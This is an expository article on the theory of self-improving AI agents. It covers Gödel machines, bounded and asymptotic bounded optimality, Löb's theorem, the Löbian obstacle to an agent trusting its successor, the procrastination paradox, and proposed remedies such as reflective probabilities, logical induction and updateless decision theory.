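No published work seems to compare Gödel machines directly with bounded-optimal programs. Schmidhuber compares his design at length with those of Levin and Hutter but does not cite Russell. The nearest thing is perhaps a definition by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. Their agents are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. They read an input and produce an output at every clock tick, so the environment does not pause while they compute.

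Zimmermann and his co-authors define an agent's loss in an environment as how far its score falls below that of the best agent in a given family. A "Gödel agent" is one whose largest loss over all the environments is as small as possible.

The three rules show how this differs from bounded optimality. Suppose there are three agents, each a program that runs a different one of the rules, and the deadline may be 3, 6 or 8 seconds.

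| Program | Loss at 3 seconds | Loss at 6 seconds | Loss at 8 seconds | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rule 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Rule 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Rule 2 is the Gödel agent whatever the probabilities of the three deadlines, but the bounded-optimal program depends on those probabilities. If the 8-second deadline has a probability of 80% and the other two have 10% each, rule 3 has the highest average score, 0.56 compared with 0.45 for rule 2. Minimising the largest loss therefore suits a designer who knows which environments are possible but not how likely they are.

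A Gödel agent, like a bounded-optimal program, is defined by how well it performs, and the definition gives no method for finding one. Zimmermann and colleagues contrast this with Schmidhuber's detailed account of a Gödel machine's internal workings, and leave open exactly how Gödel agents and Gödel machines are related. They tried a crude search, drawing 100,000 random agents for each number of internal states from two to eight and running them all in 500 random environments. The lowest worst-case loss that any agent achieved across these environments fell as the number of states rose, but each extra state helped less.

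### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Strict bounded optimality may be too demanding to yield many general results. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, modelled on the way computer scientists ignore constant factors when they compare algorithms. Let kM be the machine M made k times as fast, or given k times as much memory. Let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest score that program l gets on M in any environment of complexity n. The program l is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

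V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

So on a machine k times as fast, l does at least as well in the worst case as any program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. There is also an average-case version, which drops n and uses the expected score:

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′

The definition speeds up the machine instead of giving the program more time, because these programs decide for themselves how long to run.

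In the zip-code example, rule 3 misses a 6-second deadline. On a machine 7/6 times as fast, it finishes in 6 seconds and scores 0.7, which is more than any sequence of the three rules scores on the original machine. Rule 3 is therefore asymptotically bounded-optimal for this task. Rule 1 isn't, because a faster machine can't raise its quality above 0.2.

A program may meet this standard for one kind of time pressure and fail it for another. Russell and Subramanian call a program *universal* if it meets the standard for every kind in a given family, such as all fixed deadlines, all random deadlines and all costs per second. They also showed how to build one. The designer finds a good program for a fixed deadline of 1 unit of time, another for 2 units, another for 4, then 8 and so on, and runs them one after another. With the three rules and a unit of one second, the sequence is

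nothing, rule 1, rule 1, rule 3, ...

A machine four times as fast is always enough if each program in the sequence is the best for its own deadline. For any time t, let D be the first deadline in the doubling series that is at least t. D is less than 2t, because otherwise the previous deadline, D/2, would already be at least t. The programs up to and including the one for D take at most D + D/2 + D/4 + ..., which is less than 2D and so less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, they all finish before t, so by then the universal program has an answer at least as good as any program on M could have by time t.

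Consider again the deadline that is equally likely to come at any moment from 0 to 10 seconds. On M itself, the universal program finishes rule 1 at 2 seconds, repeats it by 4 seconds and would finish rule 3 at 11, so it scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The best sequence scores 0.25. On 4M, the universal program finishes rule 1 at 0.5 seconds and rule 3 at 2.75 seconds:

V = 0.225 × 0.2 + 0.725 × 0.7 ≈ 0.55

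In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorter simulation, the universal program on a machine four times as fast had higher throughput and accuracy than the bounded-optimal programs at every letter arrival rate they tried.

The construction would have protected the designer who was wrong about the deadline. On a machine twice as fast, the universal program finishes rule 3 after 5.5 seconds, in time for the real deadline of 7, and scores 700. It uses extra speed in place of knowledge about the deadline, and needs no axioms or proofs. It does need a way to tell when to stop, and a signal at the deadline is enough. If the score instead falls with each second that passes, the designer has to supply a target quality at which the program should stop and act.

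Universal programs may also make the designer's search easier, because the designer can build a large system from them and decide separately how to divide the time among the parts. In many cases, that division is a tractable problem.

### Does a Gödel machine meet the looser standard?

A Gödel machine can be asymptotically bounded-optimal if it starts with a solver that already is. Suppose the solver has a factor of k and the Gödel machine gives it half of every stretch of time. On a computer 2k times as fast as the original, the solver runs as it would by itself on one k times as fast. If the axioms are true and everything fits in memory, later rewrites cannot lower the expected score, so the whole Gödel machine meets the average-case standard with a factor of 2k. The universal program has a factor of 4 by itself, so a Gödel machine that uses it as the solver has a factor of 8. To meet the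 worst-case standard, the Gödel machine would need a utility function that scores worst cases, which Schmidhuber's design permits.

In that case the solver provides the guarantee and the searcher only doubles the factor. Proof search has more difficulty bringing a poor solver up to the standard. The sorter that starts with rule 1 and needs 2,000 seconds of searching can match the ideal score of 700 only if it finishes the search and runs rule 3 before the first letter's deadline. It must do 2,007 seconds of work in 7 seconds, so k is about 287. For a proof technique of 20 instructions, the worst-case bound on the search gives a k of nearly 10^33. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless k were enormous", and a k of that size surely counts as enormous.

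The worst-case standard also requires the same k to work for environments of every complexity above n₀. This is possible if one proof covers them all. But if each increase in complexity requires a new proof, found by a technique one instruction longer than the last, the bound on the search time grows 64-fold at every step, and no fixed k is sure to be enough.

Extra speed is no help if the axioms are too weak to prove that the better program is better. It may also come too late for a machine that has deleted its searcher after a small improvement, like the one that settled for 11 units a day. (On a faster machine, though, the searcher would have found more, so the proof that justified deleting it might no longer exist.)

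The main theorem of *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects each proposed update can accept every improvement and reject everything else. A test that accepts only improvements must therefore miss some of them. The proof uses an update whose behaviour depends on the verdict. It is harmful if accepted and an improvement if rejected, so either verdict is wrong. The paper includes a version of the result in the proof language Lean and extends it to partly random procedures with a bounded chance of error.

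This does not prove that a Gödel machine must fail the looser standard, because the machine can miss many improvements and still find one route to a program that is good enough. *The Self-Improvement Problem* also shows that a reliable test is possible if the number of proposals is finite and known, and if the test uses a score that it can compute in limited time, because the procedure can then check every proposal. But that score is only a proxy for the true one, and a series of accepted updates can raise the proxy while lowering the true score. A list of every possible program for an 8-megabyte machine would be finite, but far too long for the machine to check in its lifetime.

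## Why is it hard for a program to prove that its successor can be trusted?

A program that acts only on proofs cannot, in general, prove that a successor that uses the same formal system will act well. The proof would have to rely on the principle that whatever the system proves is true, and Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system can prove this about a statement only if it can already prove the statement itself. So the program may have to reject a successor that differs only in being faster, even though its designers would readily install it.

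### Löb's theorem

Logicians can give every statement and every proof a code number, so a formal system that describes whole numbers can also describe its own proofs. Let A be such a system, at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and write □P for the statement "A proves P". An arrow means "if ... then". The statement

□P → P

then means that P is true if A proves it. Anyone who believes that A is sound believes this for every P.

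Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers the case where P is 0 = 1. Because 0 = 1 is false, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that A never proves 0 = 1, which is to say that A is consistent. If A is consistent, it cannot prove this.

Löb's theorem covers every other statement as well. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later with a more general result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts:

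If A proves □P → P, then A proves P.

The theorem does not restrict A if P is something A can prove, such as 2 + 2 = 4. But if A cannot prove P, it also cannot prove that a proof of P would be reliable.

Löb's argument uses three facts about A:

- Fact 1: If A proves P, then A also proves □P. A proof is a finite object, and A can confirm each of its steps.
- Fact 2: A proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Joining a proof of "if P, then Q" to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
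- Fact 3: A proves □P → □□P. This is Fact 1 again, but now as a theorem of A.

The argument also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any P, Gödel's methods produce a sentence L that A proves equivalent to □L → P. In words, L is "If this sentence is provable, then P."

Now assume that A proves □P → P. Every line of the table is then a theorem of A.

| Line | Theorem | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
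| 1 | L → (□L → P) | If L is true, then P follows from the provability of L | Definition of L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Line 1 is provable | Fact 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | If L is provable, so is "if L is provable, then P" | Fact 2 and line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | If L is provable, and provably so, then P is provable | Fact 2 and line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | If L is provable, then it is provably so | Fact 3 |
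| 6 | □L → □P | If L is provable, then P is provable | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | If P is provable, then P is true | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → P | If L is provable, then P is true | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | L is true | Line 8 and the definition of L |
| 10 | □L | L is provable | Fact 1 and line 9 |
| 11 | P | P is true | Lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any P. The proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and A proves P at line 11. If P is 0 = 1, the table proves Gödel's second theorem, because a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

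### One proof or all proofs

A machine can get around this limit when it is dealing with a single finished proof. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the same system. The assistant reports that it has proved P, a statement that would justify some action. The machine can conclude that P is provable (□P), but it cannot infer P from this. It can still get the proof and check it line by line, or its designer can allow it to act on □P as well as on P.

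A program cannot check proofs that nobody has found yet. If its successor acts independently, the program has to approve all of the successor's future judgements in advance. That requires a single proof covering every case, and being able to prove each case separately does not guarantee that such a proof exists.

Let P(g) be the statement "the number g is not the code of a proof in A of 0 = 1". Weaver shows that A can prove that, for every g, A proves P(g). If g is not the code of such a proof, a finite check confirms it, so A proves P(g). If g is the code of such a proof, A is inconsistent and proves everything, including P(g). But A cannot prove that P(g) is true for every g, because that is the statement that A is consistent. Every consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic has this gap.

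### A parent and its child

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) worked out what this means for self-modifying programs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) explain in *Understanding Trust* that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent maintains them over time. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted their agent's rule for choosing actions to tile. The agent, called the parent, takes an action only after proving in A that the action achieves the parent's goal, and it tries to build a child that follows the same rule.

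Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is for two memory registers to hold numbers that sum to 8 and multiply to 12. The parent could easily write 2 and 6 itself. With a harder goal, though, it might do better to leave the search to a faster child, and then it would not know in advance what the child was going to write. From the child's code it can prove only this:

If the child writes x and y, then □(x + y = 8 and x × y = 12).

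To approve the child, it has to prove this:

If the child writes x and y, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12.

The parent also has to prove that the child will write something. The two lines differ only by a □, which the parent has to remove for every pair of numbers the child might write. By Löb's theorem, A can remove it for a given pair only if A can prove that the pair meets the goal. A can prove this for 2 and 6, but for 1 and 1 it would have to prove that 1 + 1 = 8, which is false.

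The parent can prove that 1 + 1 is not 8, but it cannot prove that the child will never find a proof that 1 + 1 is 8, because that would require proving that A is consistent. It therefore cannot rule out that the child will write 1 and 1, even though it has the child's complete code and reasons in the same way. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle.

In such a small case, the parent could build a different child that adds and multiplies the numbers before writing them and stops if the results are wrong. The parent can prove that this child is safe without assuming anything about A, because the child relies on a calculation instead of a proof. But this works only when a quick calculation can test whether an action meets the goal. An agent whose goal is to maximize total reward over its whole life has no such test.

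### A chain of weaker systems

Löb's theorem does not stop a parent from trusting a child that reasons in a weaker system, if the parent's own system proves the weaker one sound. Fallenstein and Soares describe a series of such systems. A₀ is the set theory ZFC. Each later system contains the one before it, plus axioms stating that whatever the one before it proves is true:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + "if Aₙ proves P, then P", for every P

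All of these systems are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the added axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is a kind of infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists.

An agent that reasons in A₇ can approve a successor that reasons in A₆, which can approve one that reasons in A₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in ZFC and cannot justify an eighth in the same way. Even a small rewrite uses one of the seven steps, so an agent that adjusted itself once a minute would reach ZFC in seven minutes.

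The agent can also prove less after every step. In the earlier example, a machine pays 1 unit for a guard against the halting of a certain Turing machine. If that Turing machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC, an agent that reasons in A₁ can prove that it will never halt, so the agent can remove the guard and save the unit. Its successor, which reasons in ZFC, cannot prove this and has to keep paying for the guard.

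An agent that starts with A₁₀₀₀ can rewrite itself a thousand times. A designer could combine all the systems A₀, A₁, A₂, ... into one, and an agent using the combined system could give its first successor any of them, such as the billionth. But the agent has to choose a specific one, and the number goes down with each rewrite after that. Logicians can define still stronger systems, but any descending chain through them also ends after finitely many steps.

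### The suggester and the verifier

Fallenstein and Soares used a simple design to find the exact step at which an agent's proof breaks down. The agent makes an observation o and chooses an action a, and EU(o, a) is the expected utility of that choice. The agent has a *fallback policy*, fb, that it can always use, such as doing nothing. It also has a *suggester*, which may be very clever but which nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes an action a together with a proof in A of the statement

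EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o))

A *verifier* checks the proof. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the fallback action otherwise. As long as A is sound, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

Now suppose the suggested action is a rewrite that installs a new agent of the same design, with its own suggester, a fallback policy fb′ and a formal system A′. The new agent will make an observation o′ and respond with the action new(o′), and EU′ gives expected utilities at that step. To justify the rewrite, the old agent can argue from three premises:

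1. EU(o, a) is the average of EU′(o′, new(o′)) over the possible next observations. (Fallenstein and Soares add a term for the chance that outside forces interfere with the agent's workings.)
2. The average of EU′(o′, fb′(o′)) is at least EU(o, fb(o)). In other words, the new fallback policy does at least as well as the old one.
3. For every o′, EU′(o′, new(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, fb′(o′)). In other words, the new agent never does worse than its own fallback policy.

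The required inequality follows from these three. Premises 1 and 2 concern the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares simply assume that the agent can prove them. Premise 3 looks obvious, because the new agent either uses its fallback policy or has a proof that another action is at least as good. But the old agent has to get from the existence of that proof to the truth of what it proves, so it needs a fourth premise:

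4. For every n, if A′ proves P(n), then P(n) is true.

Premise 4 fails when A′ is the same system as A. If P(n) is 0 = 1, the premise means that A is consistent, which A cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose instead that P(n) is the claim that a given action is at least as good as the new fallback action. By Löb's theorem, A could then prove premise 4 only if it also proved that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback action. The new fallback policy would then be the worst possible policy.

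For example, suppose a mail sorter's fallback policy is a rule that scores 0.5 on both light and heavy days, which are equally common. The sorter could install a better suggester and keep the same fallback policy. If the new suggester never finds anything, the sorter still averages 0.5. It can do worse only if its verifier accepts a valid proof of something false, for instance that a rule scoring 0.2 on light days is at least as good on those days as the fallback rule. The sorter would then use the worse rule on light days, and its average would fall to 0.35. No such proof exists if A is sound, but the sorter cannot prove that A is sound, so it keeps its old suggester.

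The sorter's designers used the same argument when they decided to build it. They could rely on premise 4 because they had reasons from outside A to believe that A is sound. Since a formal system can refer to itself, they could try to pass this confidence on by adding premise 4 to A as an axiom. But by Löb's theorem the enlarged system is inconsistent, so the sorter could justify any action, including putting off an important task forever, a problem Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox.

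### Does the obstacle stop a Gödel machine?

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent proves that an action achieves a goal, whereas a Gödel machine proves that one action has a higher expected utility than another. This difference does not remove the difficulty, which arises because the successor will act on proofs, whatever those proofs are about. Fallenstein and Soares's agent also compares expected utilities, and it still needs premise 4.

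Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is, unusually, to remain a Gödel machine. In their model, this counts as rewriting itself into an identical copy. The machine therefore faces the obstacle on both sides of its target theorem, which compares the proposed rewrite with carrying on unchanged.

One side of the comparison is the utility of switching to the new software. If that software will make further rewrites based on proofs in A, the machine has to show that those rewrites will do no harm, which requires premise 4.

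The machine must also consider the utility of continuing unmodified. If A were inconsistent, the unmodified machine might accept any program its searcher produced, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot show that continuing would be worse than switching. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than its fallback. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which uses ≥ instead of >, has the same problem, because a machine that had found the best program by luck would still do better than one that switched.

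Their conclusion seems too broad, because some environments limit how much any machine could earn. Suppose the machine earns 1 unit each time it presses a lever, can press it once per step, and can earn nothing any other way. At the switching time it has 1,000 steps left, and its solver needs another 200 to finish a set-up phase. The candidate rewrite deletes the proof searcher, takes 10 steps to install and then presses the lever until the end, earning 990 units. If the machine continues instead, it can earn no more than 950 units, because any later rewrite will need at least 50 steps for checking and installation. The candidate rewrite therefore earns more whatever the searcher would have proved, so the machine can prove the target theorem without knowing whether A is consistent.

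The argument fails if there may also be a lever that yields 2 units a press. The unmodified machine might then earn up to 1,900 units, and the machine would have to prove some other way that its searcher would not discover the better lever.

Schmidhuber claims that any proof of a target theorem automatically shows that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. If A is sound, this is true of every such proof that exists. The obstacle does not refute the claim, but it makes it doubtful that such proofs exist in the cases that matter most. The Global Optimality Theorem assumes that A is consistent. Schmidhuber can assume this because he is reasoning about the machine from outside, but the machine cannot assume it in its own proofs, where it would need the assumption to show that its successor's later rewrites will be good. The theorem may therefore apply to far fewer rewrites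 than Schmidhuber's examples suggest.

How much a rewrite depends on trust in later proofs varies with what happens to the searcher:

| Rewrite | Proofs the machine will act on afterwards | Can it justify the rewrite without trusting A? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the searcher and run a fixed program | None | Yes, if continuing could not earn as much even with the best later rewrite |
| Speed up the searcher and give the saved time to the solver | The same as before, or nearly | Possibly |
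| Speed up the searcher and use the saved time for more searching | Some that the old searcher would not have reached | Not by the obvious argument |
| Try proof techniques in a different order | Different ones | Not by the obvious argument |
| Move to a weaker formal system that A proves sound | Only proofs in the weaker system | Yes for the successor, but it still needs a limit on what continuing could earn |

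The second row describes the rewrite from the earlier worked example, in which a patch doubled the speed of a subroutine and the solver got the saved time. If the patched searcher tries the same proof techniques at the same times and gets the same results, the machine will make the same later rewrites with or without the patch. It does not have to determine whether those rewrites are good, because they appear on both sides of the comparison, and the only difference is the solver's extra steps. The machine has to be designed to meet this condition, because proof techniques can read its memory, so a few of them might reach different results when the patch is there, and the solver's extra actions might change the inputs that other techniques use.

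If the new searcher uses the time it saves to search further, it will examine proofs that the old one would never have reached before the end of the machine's life. The machine can approve these proofs in advance only if it can show that they will not lead to harmful rewrites. It cannot use the natural argument, that A proves only true things, because Löb's theorem rules out that general argument. The theorem does not rule out every proof about every rewrite, so the machine might still find another reason in a particular case.

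Schmidhuber expects that a Gödel machine will often keep searching for proofs after a rewrite and will merely speed up parts of its searcher or change the order in which it generates proofs. He associates deleting the searcher with "uninteresting environments", such as the one with the lever. The obstacle therefore matters most for the rewrites he considers typical. A designer could avoid some of it by restricting which parts of the code the machine may rewrite, as Weaver suggests, but then the machine could no longer change everything about itself, which was one of Schmidhuber's main aims.

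A known deadline weakens the obstacle. Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a machine with a million steps left can find only fairly short ones. It needs to prove only that no false target theorem has a proof short enough to find in that time. If the environment is predictable, a finite computation could confirm this, so a sufficiently strong consistent system can prove it. Checking every possible proof would take far too long. Logicians know much shorter ways to prove statements of this kind, but the proofs still get longer as the limit on length rises. The machine would therefore need a longer proof to approve a successor that can use longer proofs, and it would have to find that proof with its old searcher before its own deadline.

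## Can the obstacle to self-trust be avoided?

The Löbian obstacle can be avoided, but every known remedy has limitations. Some remedies restrict the goals that an agent can have. Others replace proof with probability, and their guarantees hold only in the long run or depend on strong assumptions about what the agent believes. A remedy must also keep the agent from trusting its later self completely, because an agent with complete trust can put off an important task forever.

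### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this failure, the procrastination paradox, with an agent that wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. Pressing is its fallback action, so it waits only if it has proved that waiting is at least as good.

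Suppose its formal system includes the axiom that whatever its later self proves is true. It can then reason as follows:

1. If the agent waits now, its later self will either press the button or wait.
2. If the later self presses, the button gets pressed.
3. If the later self waits, it must have proved that the button will still get pressed. Whatever it proves is true, so the button will get pressed.
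4. The button gets pressed in either case, so waiting is as good as pressing.

The agent therefore waits. The same proof is available at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. The mistake is in step 3, where each agent relies on a later one and none ever has to act. A deadline would remove the problem. If the button stopped working after 1,000 steps, the agent at step 1,000 would have no later self to rely on and would press it.

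An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button immediately. It has no axiom that ZFC's theorems are true, so step 3 fails. If ZFC is sound, the agent can't prove by another route that waiting is safe either. Such a proof would make it wait at every step, so the button would never be pressed and ZFC would have proved something false. Here the Löbian obstacle prevents a bad decision, so a good remedy has to allow useful rewrites without allowing endless delay.

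### Trusting a stronger system

An agent that moves to a weaker system with every rewrite eventually runs out of systems. Fallenstein found a sequence that goes up instead. Call its systems B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. All of them are sound, and each one proves that the next can be trusted about a certain class of statements:

Bₙ proves "if Bₙ₊₁ proves P, then P", for every P of the form "Q(m) holds for every number m"

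Here Q(m) must be a statement that a finite computation can settle, such as "the machine has not destroyed the world by step m". The numbering never runs out, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. No finite computation could refute the claim that somebody will eventually press the button, so that claim is excluded and the paradox doesn't return.

An agent that maximizes reward over an endless life seems to need claims outside this class too. Fallenstein and Soares bring them inside by giving each step a weight, with a finite total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action is at least as good as the fallback exactly when the following holds for every m and n:

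(weighted reward from the action up to step m) + (all the weight after step m) ≥ (weighted reward from the fallback up to step n)

The left side is the most the action could still earn, and the right side is what the fallback has already earned. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Suppose also that the fallback earns a full reward at the first step, worth 1/2, while the action earns nothing in the first two steps. The remaining weights sum to 1/4, so the action can earn at most 1/4, which is less than the fallback already has. Two steps are therefore enough to refute the claim that the action is as good as the fallback.

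This requires rewards and weights that a program can compute. It also makes the distant future count for very little. With these weights, everything after step 20 gets less than a millionth of the total weight.

### Trust that runs down by one step

Parametric polymorphism, another of Fallenstein's methods, lets every agent in the chain use the same system. The system contains a symbol, κ, for a whole number whose value no axiom specifies. In place of full trust it has a weaker axiom:

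If κ > 0 and the system proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1) is true.

The agent's goal is to keep the world safe for the next κ steps. Suppose a parent builds a child that acts only after proving that its action will keep the world safe for κ steps. The parent can infer from the existence of that proof only that the world will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the child takes over. But the parent keeps the world safe during the present step, which makes κ steps in total, so it can approve the child. The child can approve its own child in the same way.

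The argument works whether κ is ten or a billion, so a designer outside the system can conclude that the world will stay safe indefinitely. The agent can't conclude this because, for all it can prove, κ is small and its descendants will use an inconsistent system after κ steps. But its goal covers only those κ steps.

This approach requires the designer to be able to divide the goal into conditions on individual steps. The goal "somebody presses the button eventually" can't be divided this way. An agent with this goal presses the button because it can't rule out that κ is 0, and if κ is 0, it has no grounds for trusting its later self.

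A simpler remedy is to change what the agent has to prove. In James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a program is asked either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designer wants every later successor to keep accepting chocolate. A program that accepts only successors it has proved "good" in this sense can't prove that it is good itself. Payor therefore redefines a good program as one that accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good, in the new sense. The program can now approve a copy of itself, because the copy will accept a successor only after finding such a proof.

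The program never has to infer that a successor is good from the existence of a proof that it is. Payor leaves that inference to the designer, who believes the system is sound. Payor calls the method brittle because the program would reject a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists. The idea was already at least 13 years old.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent that relies on probabilities might escape it. In 2013 the mathematician Paul Christiano, with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost completely. Tarski's theorem says that no sufficiently strong, consistent system can define truth for its own statements. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the 2013 result a "loophole"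 in that theorem.

Their function, Pr, assigns a probability to every statement, including statements about Pr, and satisfies this rule:

If a < Pr(S) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(S) < b") = 1.

So Pr gives correct information about its own values to any desired precision, but not exactly. It can't be exact because of statements such as G, defined as "Pr(G) is less than 0.5". If Pr(G) were below 0.5, Pr would assign probability 1 to that fact, which would make Pr(G) equal to 1. If Pr(G) were above 0.5, Pr would assign probability 1 to G being false, which would make Pr(G) equal to 0. So Pr(G) must be exactly 0.5, which means Pr assigns probability 0.5 to its own value for G being slightly below 0.5.

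The proof shows that such a function exists but not how to compute it, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Pr's self-trust is also limited. The rule above describes Pr from the outside, and *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that Pr must assign zero probability to the combination of its own coherence and a version of the rule stated in its own language.

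The procrastination paradox also returns in almost the same form, as *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows in a closely related setting. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Imagine an endless row of agents, each of which must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it. Otherwise, the agent may press it or not.

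Let bᵢ be the probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. If bᵢ were below 1, the probability that a later agent presses would also be below 1. Agent i would then have to press, making bᵢ equal to 1, which is a contradiction. So every bᵢ is 1. But this doesn't force any particular agent to press, and the oracle can consistently report that the button is certain to be pressed even if no agent ever presses it.

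One way to avoid the obstacle is to use a utility function on which very late actions have very little effect. If pressing at step t is worth 0.99^t, each step of delay reduces the value by 1%, so an agent that is certain of a later press still has a reason to press now. But such a function also implies that a flourishing civilization that lasts for an enormous but finite time and then dies is almost as good as one that never ends, which not everyone will accept.

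### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, unlike Pr, can in principle run on a computer. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs bet on which statements will turn out to be true. Each day it revises the prices so that no efficient betting program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The prices can be wrong on any given day, but not in a way that an efficient program could keep exploiting.

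The algorithm learns to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it learned that on some later day it would give a statement a probability of at least p, it would now give that statement a probability of at least p. Löb's theorem rules out the principle "if I prove P, then P is true", but here high confidence takes the place of provability.

The principle has to allow some imprecision. Let S be the statement "on day 1,000 the algorithm will give S a probability below 0.5". If the algorithm learned that its probability for S on day 1,000 would be at least 0.5, it should give S a probability of 0, because S would be false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the self-trust property gives the algorithm only limited-precision access to its later beliefs. A question about those beliefs can't have an exact cut-off at 0.5, so S doesn't produce a contradiction.

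These guarantees hold only in the limit, as the number of days grows. Demski and colleagues point out that the probabilities on any early day can be almost anything, and Payor describes the algorithm as computable but not practical. The algorithm also covers only beliefs, so whether an agent using it would press the button or approve a successor's decisions depends on how the agent turns those beliefs into actions.

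### Agents that maximize expected utility

In 2025, Demski and colleagues took up the question of actions by asking whether an agent that follows updateless decision theory would ever strictly prefer to modify itself. Such an agent acts in the way it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations.

An agent using UDT 1.1, one version of the theory, chooses a complete policy at the start, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the agent's behaviour, not on how the agent produces it. Under that assumption, any policy that includes a rewrite has an equivalent without one. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or pretend to do so and then behave as the rewired robot would. Both policies have the same utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer the rewrite.

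The proof is short because this agent decides everything at once and never has to trust a later decision. UDT 1.0 is more realistic, since it chooses each action when the observation arrives, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice will be red with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). It therefore chooses red whenever q is more than 2/3, even though choosing green both times would pay twice as much.

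The main theorem states that a UDT 1.0 agent doesn't strictly prefer any rewrite if five assumptions hold:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each rewrite changes the response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further rewrite |
| Fine-grained fairness | A rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it and behaving in the new way anyway |
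| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its later choice of the best action to bring at least as much as the best action itself would |
| Action coordination | The later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination of actions |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent knows that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility |

A mail sorter can illustrate the proof. On a light day, the sorter considers a rewrite that would make it use rule 2 on heavy days. By fairness, the rewrite is worth as much as pretending to make it and using rule 2 on heavy days anyway. That can't be worth more than using the best rule on heavy days. The sorter knows that it will choose what looks best when a heavy day comes, and it expects that choice to be worth as much as the best rule. So it gains nothing by fixing the choice now. It doesn't have to know which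 rule it will choose. This matters if its later self will be better informed.

Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and acknowledge weaknesses. The third assumption requires the agent to know (or overestimate) the value of its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The agent must also have probabilities about its own probabilities, and the framework they suggest for this, Christiano's, isn't computationally feasible.

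Fairness does not account for rewriting to save memory or time. The sorter that overwrote its start-up routine gained room for a larger table, which it would not have gained by only pretending to overwrite the routine. The theorem therefore covers agents that might rewrite themselves because they distrust their later decisions, but not agents that need to save these resources.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later paper that builds on the theorem, weakens the third assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold, then its preference for a rewrite is also at most ε. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the paper gives conditions under which the average preference for rewriting shrinks to zero. In one version, the agent keeps trying every combination of responses, but less and less often. If it explored only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and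 so on, it would explore in 1,000 of the first million rounds. It wouldn't have to try real rewrites, because fairness lets it test the corresponding behaviour instead.

An average can hide rare but serious exceptions. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an average preference of 0.001 over a million rounds could mean a tiny preference in every round or an overwhelming one in just 1,000 rounds. A single irreversible rewrite might do lasting damage. Each rewrite may still change only one response. The paper also leaves open what happens if the successor learns by its own process, and suggests that a mechanism from Demski's manuscript *Communication & Trust* (September 2025) might help.

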